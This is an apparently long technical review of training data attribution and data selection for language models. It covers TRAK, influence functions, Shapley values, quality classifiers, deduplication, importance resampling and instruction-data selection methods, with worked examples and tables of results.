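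On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the formula's predictions for new random subsets almost perfectly matched the true outputs, estimated by averaging 100 models per subset. Since the formula only adds up weights, this is the best evidence that additivity can hold for deep networks. But the formula may fail for subsets produced by selection, which are deliberately unusual, whereas a random half of a dataset has roughly the same mix of content as the whole.

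Nobody could train thousands of large language models to fit a datamodel. TRAK estimates one using gradients from a few models. Its first step is to treat the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values, which turns it into a logistic regression with gradients as input features. For logistic regression there is a good shortcut for the effect of removing one example. TRAK then compresses each gradient by random projection, which mixes millions of entries into a few thousand while roughly preserving dot products. The data-selection method DsDm, for example, cut gradients of 125 million entries to 16,384. The score for one model is

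$$\phi_{\text{target}}^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

where φ*ᵢ* is the compressed gradient of example *i*, Φ stacks these gradients for the whole training set, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives to the example's correct answer. An example that the model already predicts with near certainty therefore scores close to zero. Averaging over several models reduces noise. Deng and colleagues place TRAK with influence functions, because the formula is so similar and the counterfactual is again removal from a model that has already been trained.

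*TRAK* (2023) reports good results on image classifiers and on the language models BERT and mT5, but notes that the method depends on how well the linear approximation fits. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) examines each approximation separately and finds that the shortcut for estimating the effect of removing an example adds almost no error. Treating the network as linear adds a lot, though the scores still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too far can destroy that distinction. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they may not apply to a large model during fine-tuning.

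### Shapley values

To compute the Shapley value of one example in a training set of *n*, researchers average the example's contribution over all possible sets of *k* other examples. They do this for each *k* from 0 to *n* − 1, and then average the *n* results.

For A in the toy pool, the steps are:

- Joining an empty set, A lowers the loss by 4.
- Joining a set of one, it contributes 0 if the set is A′ and 4 if it is B or C, an average of 8/3.
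- Joining a set of two, it contributes 4 only to B and C, an average of 4/3.
- Joining the other three, it contributes 0.

The average of 4, 8/3, 4/3 and 0 is 2, and A′ has the same value by symmetry. B always contributes 2 and C always contributes 1, so the four values are 2, 2, 2 and 1. They add up to 7, the total reduction in loss from training on the whole pool. An example's value on the sum of two test measures is also the sum of its values on each. Examples that contribute equally get equal values, and an example that never changes the result gets zero. The Shapley value is the only score with all four properties, so it is well suited to dividing a payment among data owners.

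It suits selection less well. Adding up the values for each possible pair gives:

| Pair | Sum of Shapley values | Actual reduction in loss | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, or A′ and B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| A and A′ | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| A and C, or A′ and C | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| B and C | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Because of the three-way tie, the best pair ranks no higher than the duplicates, and the duplicates rank above A and C, which is a better pair.

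Weighting small and large sets differently in the average does not remove the problem. If each other example is present with probability *t*, A's score is 4(1 − *t*), because A helps only when A′ is absent. The leave-one-out effect is the case *t* = 1, where A's score is 0. The Banzhaf value, an alternative from game theory that is less sensitive to noise in training, uses *t* = ½ and gives 2, 2, 2 and 1 again. At *t* = 0.6 the scores are 1.6, 1.6, 2 and 1, so the top two are B and one copy of A, which is the right choice. But choosing three examples by these scores would include both copies and leave out C.

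Calculating Shapley values exactly requires training a model on every subset of the data, which means 2ⁿ models for n examples. Sampling reduces this number, but even the efficient schemes in Deng and colleagues' survey need at least roughly one training run per example. Shapley values are therefore more practical for a few dozen sources or data owners than for individual documents. For single examples, researchers usually substitute a model that is easier to analyse, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, for which the exact calculation is fast.

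### Comparing scores with retraining

Researchers can test attribution scores by checking whether they predict how a model's output changes when it is retrained on different data. They can remove one example at a time, but each removal has a tiny effect, so a common alternative is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data and train models on each. They then predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

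For the six pairs in the toy pool, Shapley values have a rank correlation of 0.50 with the actual reductions in loss, while exact leave-one-out effects have a correlation of only 0.09. The leave-one-out correlation is low because these effects measure removal from the full pool, and the test uses sets half that size. A low score can therefore mean that a method is inaccurate or that it measures something different from the test. A high score means that a method orders typical subsets well, but the method may not find the best subset, which is what a developer wants.

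### What influence functions approximate in deep networks

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. A neural network's loss has many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining in neural networks, found poor agreement and called the estimates "fragile".

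Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement to five sources:

1. Influence functions describe a model that continues from its trained parameters, whereas retraining starts afresh and may reach a different minimum.
2. Damping acts as a penalty for moving far from the trained parameters.
3. The model had not finished training, so part of what changes in the comparison is simply the effect of training for longer.
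4. The method extends a slope in a straight line.
5. Software solves for the inverse Hessian only approximately.

The first three accounted for most of the gap. The other two, which are errors in the ordinary sense, were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks tested.

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give a good answer to another question. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, and it is the solution of

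$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta^{s}) \;-\; \varepsilon\, L(z;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{s}\rVert^2$$

Here θ*ˢ* is the trained model, whether or not its training has finished. The first term penalises changes in its predictions on the training data, with *Dᵢ* measuring the change for example *i*. The second term raises the loss on *z*, and the third keeps the parameters close to their trained values. The formula describes how the model would change if it had to become worse at *z* while affecting as little else as possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents this version because the original form performs poorly in practice.

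This reply works well for explaining a finished model. If an example is mislabelled, making the model forget it is a sensible way to find out what effect the example had. The reply is less convincing for data selection, where the developer will train a new model from scratch, because the gaps that Bae and colleagues set aside are real differences between the two situations. Grosse and colleagues found that their estimates matched the new target well, but they expected the method to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They also left open how well the new target captures what researchers want to know.

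*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes that researchers should define the quantity they want to estimate before judging an approximation to it. It adds a case that none of the formulas above covers, in which a model's behaviour affects which data it collects next, so removing one example also changes the later ones.

### Randomness between training runs

Two training runs on the same data give different models because the starting parameters and batch order are random. Leave-one-out retraining measures this variation along with the effect of removing the example. Suppose the target loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing an example raises it by 0.0001 on average. Researchers would need about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it to reduce the standard error of the estimated effect to half the effect.

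Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than broken. They propose that attribution should predict how removing an example changes the distribution of models that training might produce. By this standard, an influence estimate can be accurate even if it correlates poorly with any single retrained model.

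Removing a training point can change the distribution of predictions across training runs in ways the average doesn't show. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing the point next to it shifted the average much less but made predictions vary far more from run to run. A score based only on the average would not have shown the second point's importance.

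They also proved that influence functions approximate the result of following a change through a long training run, without assuming a single minimum. The proof requires the learning rate to shrink over time and training to settle into a minimum. In their test on a small regression dataset, the two estimates reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The proof gives a better justification for influence functions than the original derivation, but most language models stop training well before they settle into a minimum. The paper's direct evidence comes from small networks. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) has since extended the distributional approach to large language models.

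### Errors that build up during training

Methods that follow the training run avoid many of these assumptions but have errors of their own. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the predictions of SGD-influence with the results of repeating training runs with one example missing from one update.

The largest avoidable error came from the optimizer. SGD-influence assumes plain gradient steps, but most developers use AdamW, a variant of Adam. Because Adam keeps a record of earlier gradients, an example affects the direction and size of later steps as well as its own. The researchers derived a version of the formula that includes these effects. The table gives rank correlations with the true effects for some of their runs:

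| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient steps | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The corrected formula is better everywhere, but it can still be poor at the higher learning rates. Most of the remaining error comes from treating each step as linear. A larger learning rate makes each step less linear, and a longer run lets more error accumulate. Close to the end of training, the corrected formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on small image networks.

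This suggests that attribution is most trustworthy over short stretches of training. The selection experiments in the same paper are consistent with this. Choosing data during training by its predicted effect a few steps ahead matched or beat choosing it by its effect over a whole earlier run. The largest model had about 1 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in larger models.

### Whether high-scoring examples contain what the model learned

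Rank correlations do not show what kind of text gets a high score. To test this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every training sentence in which their filter detected it. They trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences plausibly caused the difference. They then checked whether attribution gave those sentences high scores.

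The models were versions of GPT-2, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The properties were four grammatical patterns and facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. They compared plain gradient similarity, K-FAC, and TrackStar, which corrects compressed gradients for curvature. The baseline was BM25, a search formula that matches words and gives rare ones more weight.

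For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the right property. The best result was about 51% both for questions with restricted word order and for words like "anymore" that need a negative context, 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and 35% for facts. K-FAC was the best of the three methods on grammar, TrackStar was the best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest, which suggests that correcting for curvature is worth the effort.

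BM25 found the reflexives perfectly, since they always contain one of a few words. It matched the best attribution method on question word order and did worse on the rest. The comparison on facts was unfair, however, because the two sentences in a factual pair differ only in the answer, so subtracting one score from the other left little besides the answer's name to search for. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

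A sentence without the target property can still be a correct result. "The boy hurt his knee" might well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", and most of the apparent misses on grammar were related in a similar way. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without these sentences to check whether they mattered, but they cite concurrent work by Dai and colleagues that ran a similar test for 15 grammatical patterns. In that work, removing the most influential sentences that the filters had missed lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

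The results for facts are harder to interpret. For the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top sentences by K-FAC score mentioned both the subject and the answer, while 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text more weight. Filtering lowered accuracy on facts by less than 4 percentage points, so the model evidently learned many of them from text that the filter did not remove. All these results come from one training run per setting.

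### How far the methods agree

Attribution methods that estimate the same thing should produce similar rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Some of the methods use gradients, some use the model's internal states, and the rest measure text similarity, either with a separate language model or by counting shared words.

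The researchers tested whether two methods represent documents similarly, whether their full rankings correlate, and whether one method's scores can predict which of two random documents the other method ranks higher. Within a family such as the gradient methods, the representations were similar and the rankings agreed moderately. Across families, agreement was low on all three measures, and the rankings from gradients and from text similarity were almost uncorrelated. The results were similar across models and datasets.

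Schoenegger and Roth found almost no correlation between the full rankings from influence functions and plain gradient products, yet each method's scores could be used to predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. They take this as a sign that methods can agree on pairs of documents without agreeing on a whole ranking. But their prediction test fits a separate weight for every target example and allows that weight to be negative, so a perfectly reversed ranking counts as agreement. If the two methods agreed on some targets and gave opposite orders on others, the correlations would cancel out while the predictions would still look good. Telling agreement from reversal matters for data selection, because a reversed ranking picks the worst data.

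The study did no retraining, so it cannot show which method is right. But it casts doubt on filtering a large pool by word overlap before computing gradients, as Grosse and colleagues did for some of their searches. Their own results also give reason for caution, because the sequences that most influenced their largest model often shared few words with the text they were trying to explain.

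## Selecting data by quality, variety and resemblance to a target

Developers choose most training data by scoring the text itself, rather than by measuring each document's effect on a model. They score how good the text looks, whether the pool already contains something similar, and how closely it resembles text they want more of. These scores don't require gradients from the model they are training, so they take little enough compute to run on a whole web crawl.

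### From a web page to a training set

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, which has published snapshots of the public web since 2007. DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), an open project for comparing datasets, started with 240 trillion tokens of this text and kept 3.8 trillion. To compare datasets, the project trains identical models on them and averages their accuracy over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Shankar, in *Dataset Design for Large Language Models*, a lecture on the project, goes through the steps that a page has to survive:

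1. A program extracts the text and drops menus and footers. Doing this carefully gave a score of 24.1, against 20.7 for the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies.
2. A language filter removes pages that are not in English, about 55% of the total. Simple rules then remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or lacking in common words. One page that failed was a photo gallery whose text ran "photo No. 1 photo No. 2" and so on. Together these filters remove about 80% of documents.
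3. Deduplication removes paragraphs and documents made up mostly of word sequences that have already appeared. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, this took out 26% of the tokens and raised the score from 24.7 to 26.8.
4. A classifier scores the remaining pages for quality, and the team keeps the top 10%.
5. For the final model, the team mixes in code and mathematics from other collections.

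About 1.4% of the original documents remain at the end. The first filters keep 20% and the final classifier keeps 10% of the documents it receives, so deduplication between these steps must remove roughly 30% of what the first filters kept.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar pipeline. Removing non-English pages, adult sites and obvious junk left 36 trillion tokens. Deduplication reduced this to 20 trillion, more rules to 15 trillion, and a classifier for educational value to 1.3 trillion. In both projects the classifier makes one of the largest reductions, keeping about a tenth of the text it scores.

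### What a quality classifier selects

DCLM trained a classifier on 200,000 good documents and 200,000 random web pages, and the result depended heavily on what counted as good. The score was 35.7 when the good documents came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions, mostly written by language models, and popular explanations from a Reddit forum. Shankar says the team doesn't know why the second set did better. One suggested reason is that questions and answers match the format of the tests. If so, some of the gain may not carry over to other uses.

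To build FineWeb-Edu, the 1.3-trillion-token dataset, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt emphasised school-level material because the model might otherwise have favoured research abstracts. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the grades, used it to score all of FineWeb in 6,000 GPU-hours, and kept pages with a grade of 3 or more. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on those pages scored 37% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 33% for a model trained on unfiltered FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%.

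The filter also increased the share of text about education and history, and reduced the share about business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, and worse at predicting Reddit, Twitter and the web in general. Ettinger and colleagues limited this side effect in Olmo 3 by sorting pages into 24 topics and then into 20 quality bands within each topic, so that a page about politics was compared only with other pages about politics.

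It is natural to assume that a classifier finds web pages that resemble the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only half right. An ideal classifier ranks a document *x* by the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}$$

so a document ranks highly if it is common among the good examples and also rare in the pool. Suppose there are only three kinds of text:

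| Kind of text | Share of the pool | Share of the good examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |
| News | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Explanations | 10% | 30% | 3 |

The top 10% of this pool contains only explanations, although most of the good examples are news. A model trained on that 10% may well have a higher loss on the good examples than one trained on the whole pool.

Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections from a large web crawl, using several different sets of good examples. Accuracy on ARC's easier questions generally rose as the filter tightened. But with two of the sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. They then split one set into tenths by classifier score. Stricter filtering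 steadily lowered the loss on the top tenth and sharply raised it on the bottom tenth. Good examples that look like ordinary web text are often the weaker ones, and the classifier in effect filters those out too.

Their most striking result is that filtered web text beat its own reference set, by 53.8% to 50.1%. However, the reference set in that test was the top 20% of the crawl according to an earlier classifier, not a hand-curated set. The winning data were the top 1% according to a classifier trained on that 20%. This is good evidence that a strict filter can beat a loose one, but much weaker evidence that filtered web text beats text chosen by people.

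They also tested whether classifier scores measure quality in a more general sense. If one dataset is cleaner than another, training on it might be better even for a model that must predict the dirtier text. This was mostly true when the researchers made text dirtier by shuffling the words of some documents, but not when they used a quality classifier to rank the datasets. They conclude that these classifiers bring the training data closer to common benchmarks, which is useful but narrower than improving quality in general.

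Human judgement is not a reliable guide to which data trains a better model either. Sixteen DCLM researchers judged about 500 documents and agreed with each other only 71% of the time. A prompted language model matched their majority verdicts more often than the small classifier did (82% of documents against 73%), but the data it selected led to a lower score (28.6 against 30.2).

QuRating, another scoring method, learns from judgments about which of two documents is better. These comparisons may be easier to make consistently than grades. But Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* that the documents QuRating ranks highest are not always the best training data, because together they can lack diversity.

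Perplexity pruning needs no labelled examples of bad text. A small model, often trained on Wikipedia, computes the probability of each page, and developers discard the pages it predicts badly. In the DCLM comparison this scored 29.0, better than the 27.5 for rules alone but below the classifier. The method can keep bad pages that are easy to predict and discard good pages that are hard to predict. The photo gallery would probably pass because it is very easy to predict after the first few numbers, while an accurate page full of rare technical terms might not. Developers can remove repetitive pages like the gallery first, but it is harder to avoid discarding the technical page.

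### Removing copies and near-copies

Copies waste training compute and encourage a model to memorise text. Exact copies are easy to find, but two versions of a news story may differ by only a headline. To catch these, Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If the documents have a fraction *s* of their combined sequences in common, each fingerprint matches with probability *s*, and so

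$$P(\text{duplicate}) = 1 - (1 - s^{8})^{14}$$

At 50% overlap the probability is about 5%. It rises to 77% at 75% overlap, and at 90% a match is almost certain.

Two documents can also make the same points in different words. Semantic deduplication finds such pairs by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a paper on a family of small models, deleted exact copies first and then used this method to find near-copies. Together the two steps removed 11.6% of the tokens in its data pool. Most of the overlap was between collections that came from Common Crawl.

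*D4* (2023) groups document embeddings into clusters, removes near-duplicates, and then removes the most typical documents in each cluster, which leaves a more varied set. With a 6.7-billion-parameter model, training on the selected data reached the baseline's perplexity in about 20% fewer steps, saving about 4,300 GPU-hours. Embedding the 400-billion-token pool with a 125-million-parameter model took 888 GPU-hours, so the net saving was 3,412. The compute needed for embedding depends on the size of the pool, not the size of the model being trained, so it offsets a smaller share of the savings for larger models. *D4* estimates net savings of 20% for a 65-billion-parameter model and 22% for a 175-billion-parameter one, but these estimates were not tested by training models of those sizes.

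More deduplication does not always improve training data. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 web snapshots at once, working from the newest to the oldest. This left 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them were barely better than models trained without deduplication. In one snapshot from 2013, this removed about 90% of the text. The researchers trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained and another on the removed text, after deduplicating it separately. The model trained on the removed text performed better, and the remaining text contained more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

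The likely reason is that good pages stay online and appear in many snapshots, while a lot of junk appears only once, so the number of copies is a rough measure of quality. If a useful page appears in 90 snapshots and a spam page in one, global deduplication leaves one copy of each. The team therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, which kept 20 trillion tokens and gave better models.

But this experiment probably understates the harm from duplicates, because the models trained on a random 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens. In a sample that size, a page with a copy in every snapshot would appear fewer than two times on average. Training on the full dataset would include all 96 copies. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a pipeline that still deduplicates most web text globally, on the grounds that a much larger pool can lose some good text and still have enough.

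The DCLM team divided its data pool into 100 parts and deduplicated each one separately, hoping that few documents would have copies in different parts. Researchers later found that about 80% of the final dataset was near-duplicates and only about 1 trillion of its 3.8 trillion tokens were unique. Models trained on it were still among the best open models of their size at the time.

### Matching a target with importance weights

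Sometimes a developer has a target set and wants more text like it. DSIR, short for data selection with importance resampling, estimates how much more likely each document would be in the target set than in the pool. It does this by counting n-grams, which are single words and short runs of words. Ignoring their order, the weight of a document is

$$w(x) = \prod_{g \in x} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(g)}{p_{\text{pool}}(g)}$$

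where *g* runs over the n-grams in the document. DSIR then draws documents at random, with higher weights making a document more likely to be chosen.

Suppose the target is mathematical writing and there are only four words, counted one at a time:

| Word | Share of target | Share of pool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| number | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| proof | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| sale | 10% | 30% | 1/3 |

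The document "the number proof" has a weight of 1 × 1 × 3 = 3. "The proof sale" has a weight of 1, and "the number sale" has a weight of 1/3. If the pool holds one of each and the developer draws one document, the chances are 69%, 23% and 8%. A page that reads "proof proof proof" has a weight of 27, so DSIR would be more likely to select it than any real sentence. Developers need other filters to remove such pages first.

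DSIR uses the same kind of ratio as a quality classifier, but draws documents in proportion to it rather than applying a threshold. In the earlier pool of adverts, news and explanations, a strict threshold keeps only explanations, while DSIR's draw gives 10% adverts, 60% news and 30% explanations, the same mix as in the good examples.

Whether a classifier or a method like DSIR works better depends on how well the target set represents what the developer wants. Nait Saada and colleagues tested CRISP, a relative of DSIR that weights clusters of documents instead of n-grams. When the target was a general collection of instructions and answers, CRISP gave a lower loss on that collection, but the classifier gave better accuracy on ARC's easier questions. When those questions were the target, CRISP gave better accuracy on them than the classifier did.

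### Choosing instruction data

Instruction tuning uses far fewer examples, so developers can afford to have a large model score each one. DEITA, a widely used method, combines quality and variety in a short procedure:

1. ChatGPT rates a sample of examples for the complexity of the instruction and the quality of the response. Two 13-billion-parameter models learn to reproduce these ratings and score the whole pool.
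2. Each example's score is its complexity multiplied by its quality.
3. The developer goes down the list from the highest score and adds each example unless its embedding is too close to one already chosen.
4. The process stops when the set is large enough.

For instance, if a score multiplies difficulty by answer quality, a difficult exercise with an excellent answer might score 5 × 5 = 25, a reworded copy of it 5 × 4.8 = 24, an easier question 3 × 5 = 15, and a very hard question with a poor answer 6 × 2 = 12. A developer with room for two examples would take the first, skip the copy and take the easier question. Ranking by score alone would select both the exercise and its copy. Skipping copies needs no retraining, but it assumes that similar meaning is a good sign that the model would learn nothing new.

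*Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025) found that DEITA's complexity score is strongly biased towards long texts. The paper's own method, LASER, first sorts examples into seven kinds of task, such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, because a good answer means something different in each. A mathematical answer gets the score of its weakest step, since one wrong step can ruin a solution. For code, a model reviews and rewrites the answer, and the original scores higher if it works and needed little rewriting.

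To measure difficulty, they gave 20,000 tasks to 18 different models and trained a scorer to predict how badly an average model would do on a given task. They left out tasks that every model failed, because many of those probably contained errors. This is sensible, but it means the scorer never learned from tasks requiring skills that all 18 models lacked.

LASER scores each example by multiplying its difficulty by its quality, much as DEITA multiplies complexity by quality, but it handles variety differently. It sets a quota for each kind of task and divides the examples of that kind into a number of clusters equal to the quota. It takes the best example from each cluster unless that example is poor, then fills the remaining places with the next highest scorers.

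Mirza and colleagues selected 100,000 examples from a pool of 707,000 and tuned five models with between 1.7 and 10 billion parameters. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, LASER beat random selection, DEITA and training on the whole pool. With one of the models, 50,000 examples were enough to beat training on the whole pool. However, in a pool made up almost entirely of two kinds of task, no method clearly beat random selection. LASER restored the balance between tasks, but this did not improve the model. The researchers tested only one such pool, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

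### Setting the proportions of sources

Developers also have to decide how much text to take from each source. Methods for this measure how whole sources, rather than single documents, affect a model. DoReMi trains a small reference model on a default mixture. It then trains a small proxy model, giving more weight to sources where the proxy's loss is furthest above the reference model's. The average weights over that run become the mixture for the large model. DoReMi compares the two losses because a source full of random characters has a high loss for any model and would dominate the mixture if the weights depended on the proxy's loss alone.

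RegMix trains many small models on random data mixtures and uses regression to predict the best mixture. The Olmo 3 team used a similar method. Both methods require training new small models if the data pool changes substantially.

The best proportions also depend on how strictly developers have filtered each source. In DCLM's tests, adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources to C4, an older and lightly filtered web dataset, raised the score by 2.2 points. Adding them to DCLM's own filtered text lowered the score by 1.2 points, so even an excellent source can be worse than the text it replaces.

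### When the measures disagree

Shankar shows one page that DCLM's quality classifier rejected and one that it accepted. The rejected page is a catalogue of old fishing lures, with makers, dates and notes on cracked paint. It is repetitive and badly punctuated, but few other pages are likely to contain the same facts. The accepted page is an article on the advantages and disadvantages of buying a travel book. It has neat headings but contains very little that readers couldn't have guessed.

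That might be the right choice early in training, when a model is still learning how ordinary prose works. A model that has already trained on a million tidy advice articles probably gains almost nothing from another, but the classifier would score that article just as highly, because the score depends only on the text. Perplexity pruning has a stronger form of the same bias, since it favours text that a model can already predict. Methods that reward variety are more likely to keep the lures, which have few close neighbours, but they may keep gibberish for the same reason. With DSIR, the result depends on the target set, so the lures would do well if it contained auction listings and badly if it contained exam questions.

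The same classifier does not always reject messy writing. It accepted a clumsily worded request for help with a backup disk that had become read-only, perhaps because so many of its good examples were questions and answers. Text showing a rare skill is therefore more likely to be accepted if it is in a format common among those examples.

To tell whether a page would teach a model something new, developers have to look at a model as well as the page. *MobileLLM-R2* does this to some extent, using the FineWeb-Edu filters alongside filters built automatically from influence scores computed with proxy models. Matlin and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which attribution helps to find a criterion and an ordinary filter applies it to the pool. But unless developers update such a filter, it too will give the millionth page of a useful kind the same score as the first.

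## How surveys classify selection methods: uncertainty, reward and datamodel scores

Researchers have proposed dozens of scores for choosing instruction-tuning data, and several surveys sort them into categories. Qin and colleagues use three categories: quality, diversity and importance. Quality is an example's intrinsic value, which is high when the instruction is clear and the response is correct and relevant. Diversity is the variety across the whole dataset. Importance is an example's effect on the model's performance, which depends on how difficult the instruction is, what the model can already do and how much data the developer plans to keep.

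An importance score estimates how much a given model needs to learn from an example. A perfect answer to "What is the capital of France?" is high-quality data, but a model that already answers such questions correctly would learn almost nothing from it.

Some importance scores, such as readability formulas that count long or unfamiliar words, need only the text. Others use a model's losses, errors or gradients during training. Qin and colleagues treat what they call model-based indicators as a separate group, which they divide into uncertainty, reward and datamodel scores. Of these three, only the datamodel score estimates what would change if the model trained on a given example.

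### Prompt uncertainty

A model that understands an instruction should give much the same answer if a few unimportant words go missing. Kung, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Active Instruction Tuning*, turned this idea into a score called prompt uncertainty:

1. The model answers an instruction, and the researchers record the probability *p*₀ that it gave to its own answer.
2. They make *k* altered copies of the instruction, dropping each word with a probability of 20%.
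3. For each altered copy *j*, they compute the probability *pⱼ* that the model now gives to the same answer.
4. They average the absolute differences.

$$U = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lvert p_0 - p_j \rvert$$

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.60, and four altered copies of the instruction change this to 0.55, 0.30, 0.65 and 0.20. The differences are 0.05, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.40, so *U* is 0.20. For a second instruction the probability is also 0.60, but the altered copies give 0.58, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.59, so *U* is 0.015. A developer would choose the first instruction, because the model seems more uncertain about what that instruction asks for.

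Qin and colleagues' survey puts a minus sign in front of this formula. They still recommend choosing examples with high prompt uncertainty, but the minus sign changes the scores in the example to −0.20 and −0.015, so the instruction that the model handles consistently gets the highest score. The original paper's formula has no minus sign, so the survey's version is a mistake, and a developer who copied it would select the wrong data.

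A second difference is that Kung and colleagues use the probability of an answer the model wrote itself, so they can score a task before anyone has written a reference answer. Qin and colleagues' notation uses the probabilities of the response in the dataset, which must already exist.

Kung and colleagues used the score to choose whole tasks, averaging it over ten inputs per task with 20 altered instructions each. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on 68 random tasks, added the 68 highest-scoring tasks from a pool of 620, trained a new model and repeated the process. This gave better overall results on 119 unseen tasks than adding random tasks or choosing by perplexity, until they had used about half the pool. They also tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model with a pool of 52,000 instructions. Human and AI judges nearly always preferred the resulting models to those trained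 on randomly selected instructions up to 8,000 instructions, but the advantage shrank at 16,000.

Another experiment tested whether prompt uncertainty measures how unfamiliar a kind of task is to the model. The researchers trained a model on four word-analogy tasks and then rescored four other analogy tasks and 620 unrelated ones. Prompt uncertainty fell by an average of 0.039 on the new analogy tasks and 0.0018 on the unrelated ones, so it seems to measure unfamiliarity. The probability of the model's answers did not rise on the new analogy tasks, so measuring confidence alone would not have revealed the change.

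The researchers also divided tasks into three groups. Ambiguous tasks had high prompt uncertainty, easy tasks had low uncertainty and confident answers, and difficult tasks had low uncertainty and unconfident answers. Training on ambiguous tasks beat random selection, but training on difficult tasks did not help, however many were added. The difficult group may partly result from how uncertainty is calculated. If an answer starts with a probability of 0.02, altered instructions can lower it by at most 0.02, so a task with improbable answers can hardly get a high uncertainty score unless some alteration makes the answer much more likely.

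### Reward-based necessity

A reward model gives an answer a number for how good people would probably think it is, after training on human judgments of other answers. To measure necessity, the developer has the model under development answer each instruction and passes its answers to the reward model:

$$N = r(\text{instruction},\ \text{the model's own answer})$$

The developer keeps an instruction if *N* is below some threshold, because a low score means that the model cannot yet answer it well.

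A reward model can also score the response already in the dataset, and in that case the developer wants a high number. Du, Zong and Zhang (2023), in *MoDS*, use the same reward model in both ways:

1. The reward model scores every instruction with its dataset response, and the developer keeps pairs that score above a threshold α.
2. From these, an algorithm picks a varied seed set by repeatedly adding the instruction furthest from those already chosen, using embeddings to measure distance.
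3. The developer tunes the pretrained model on the seed set, and the tuned model answers all the instructions that passed the first step.
4. The reward model scores these answers. The developer keeps instructions where the score is below a threshold β, and picks a varied subset of them.
5. The developer combines this subset with the seed set and tunes the original pretrained model on both.

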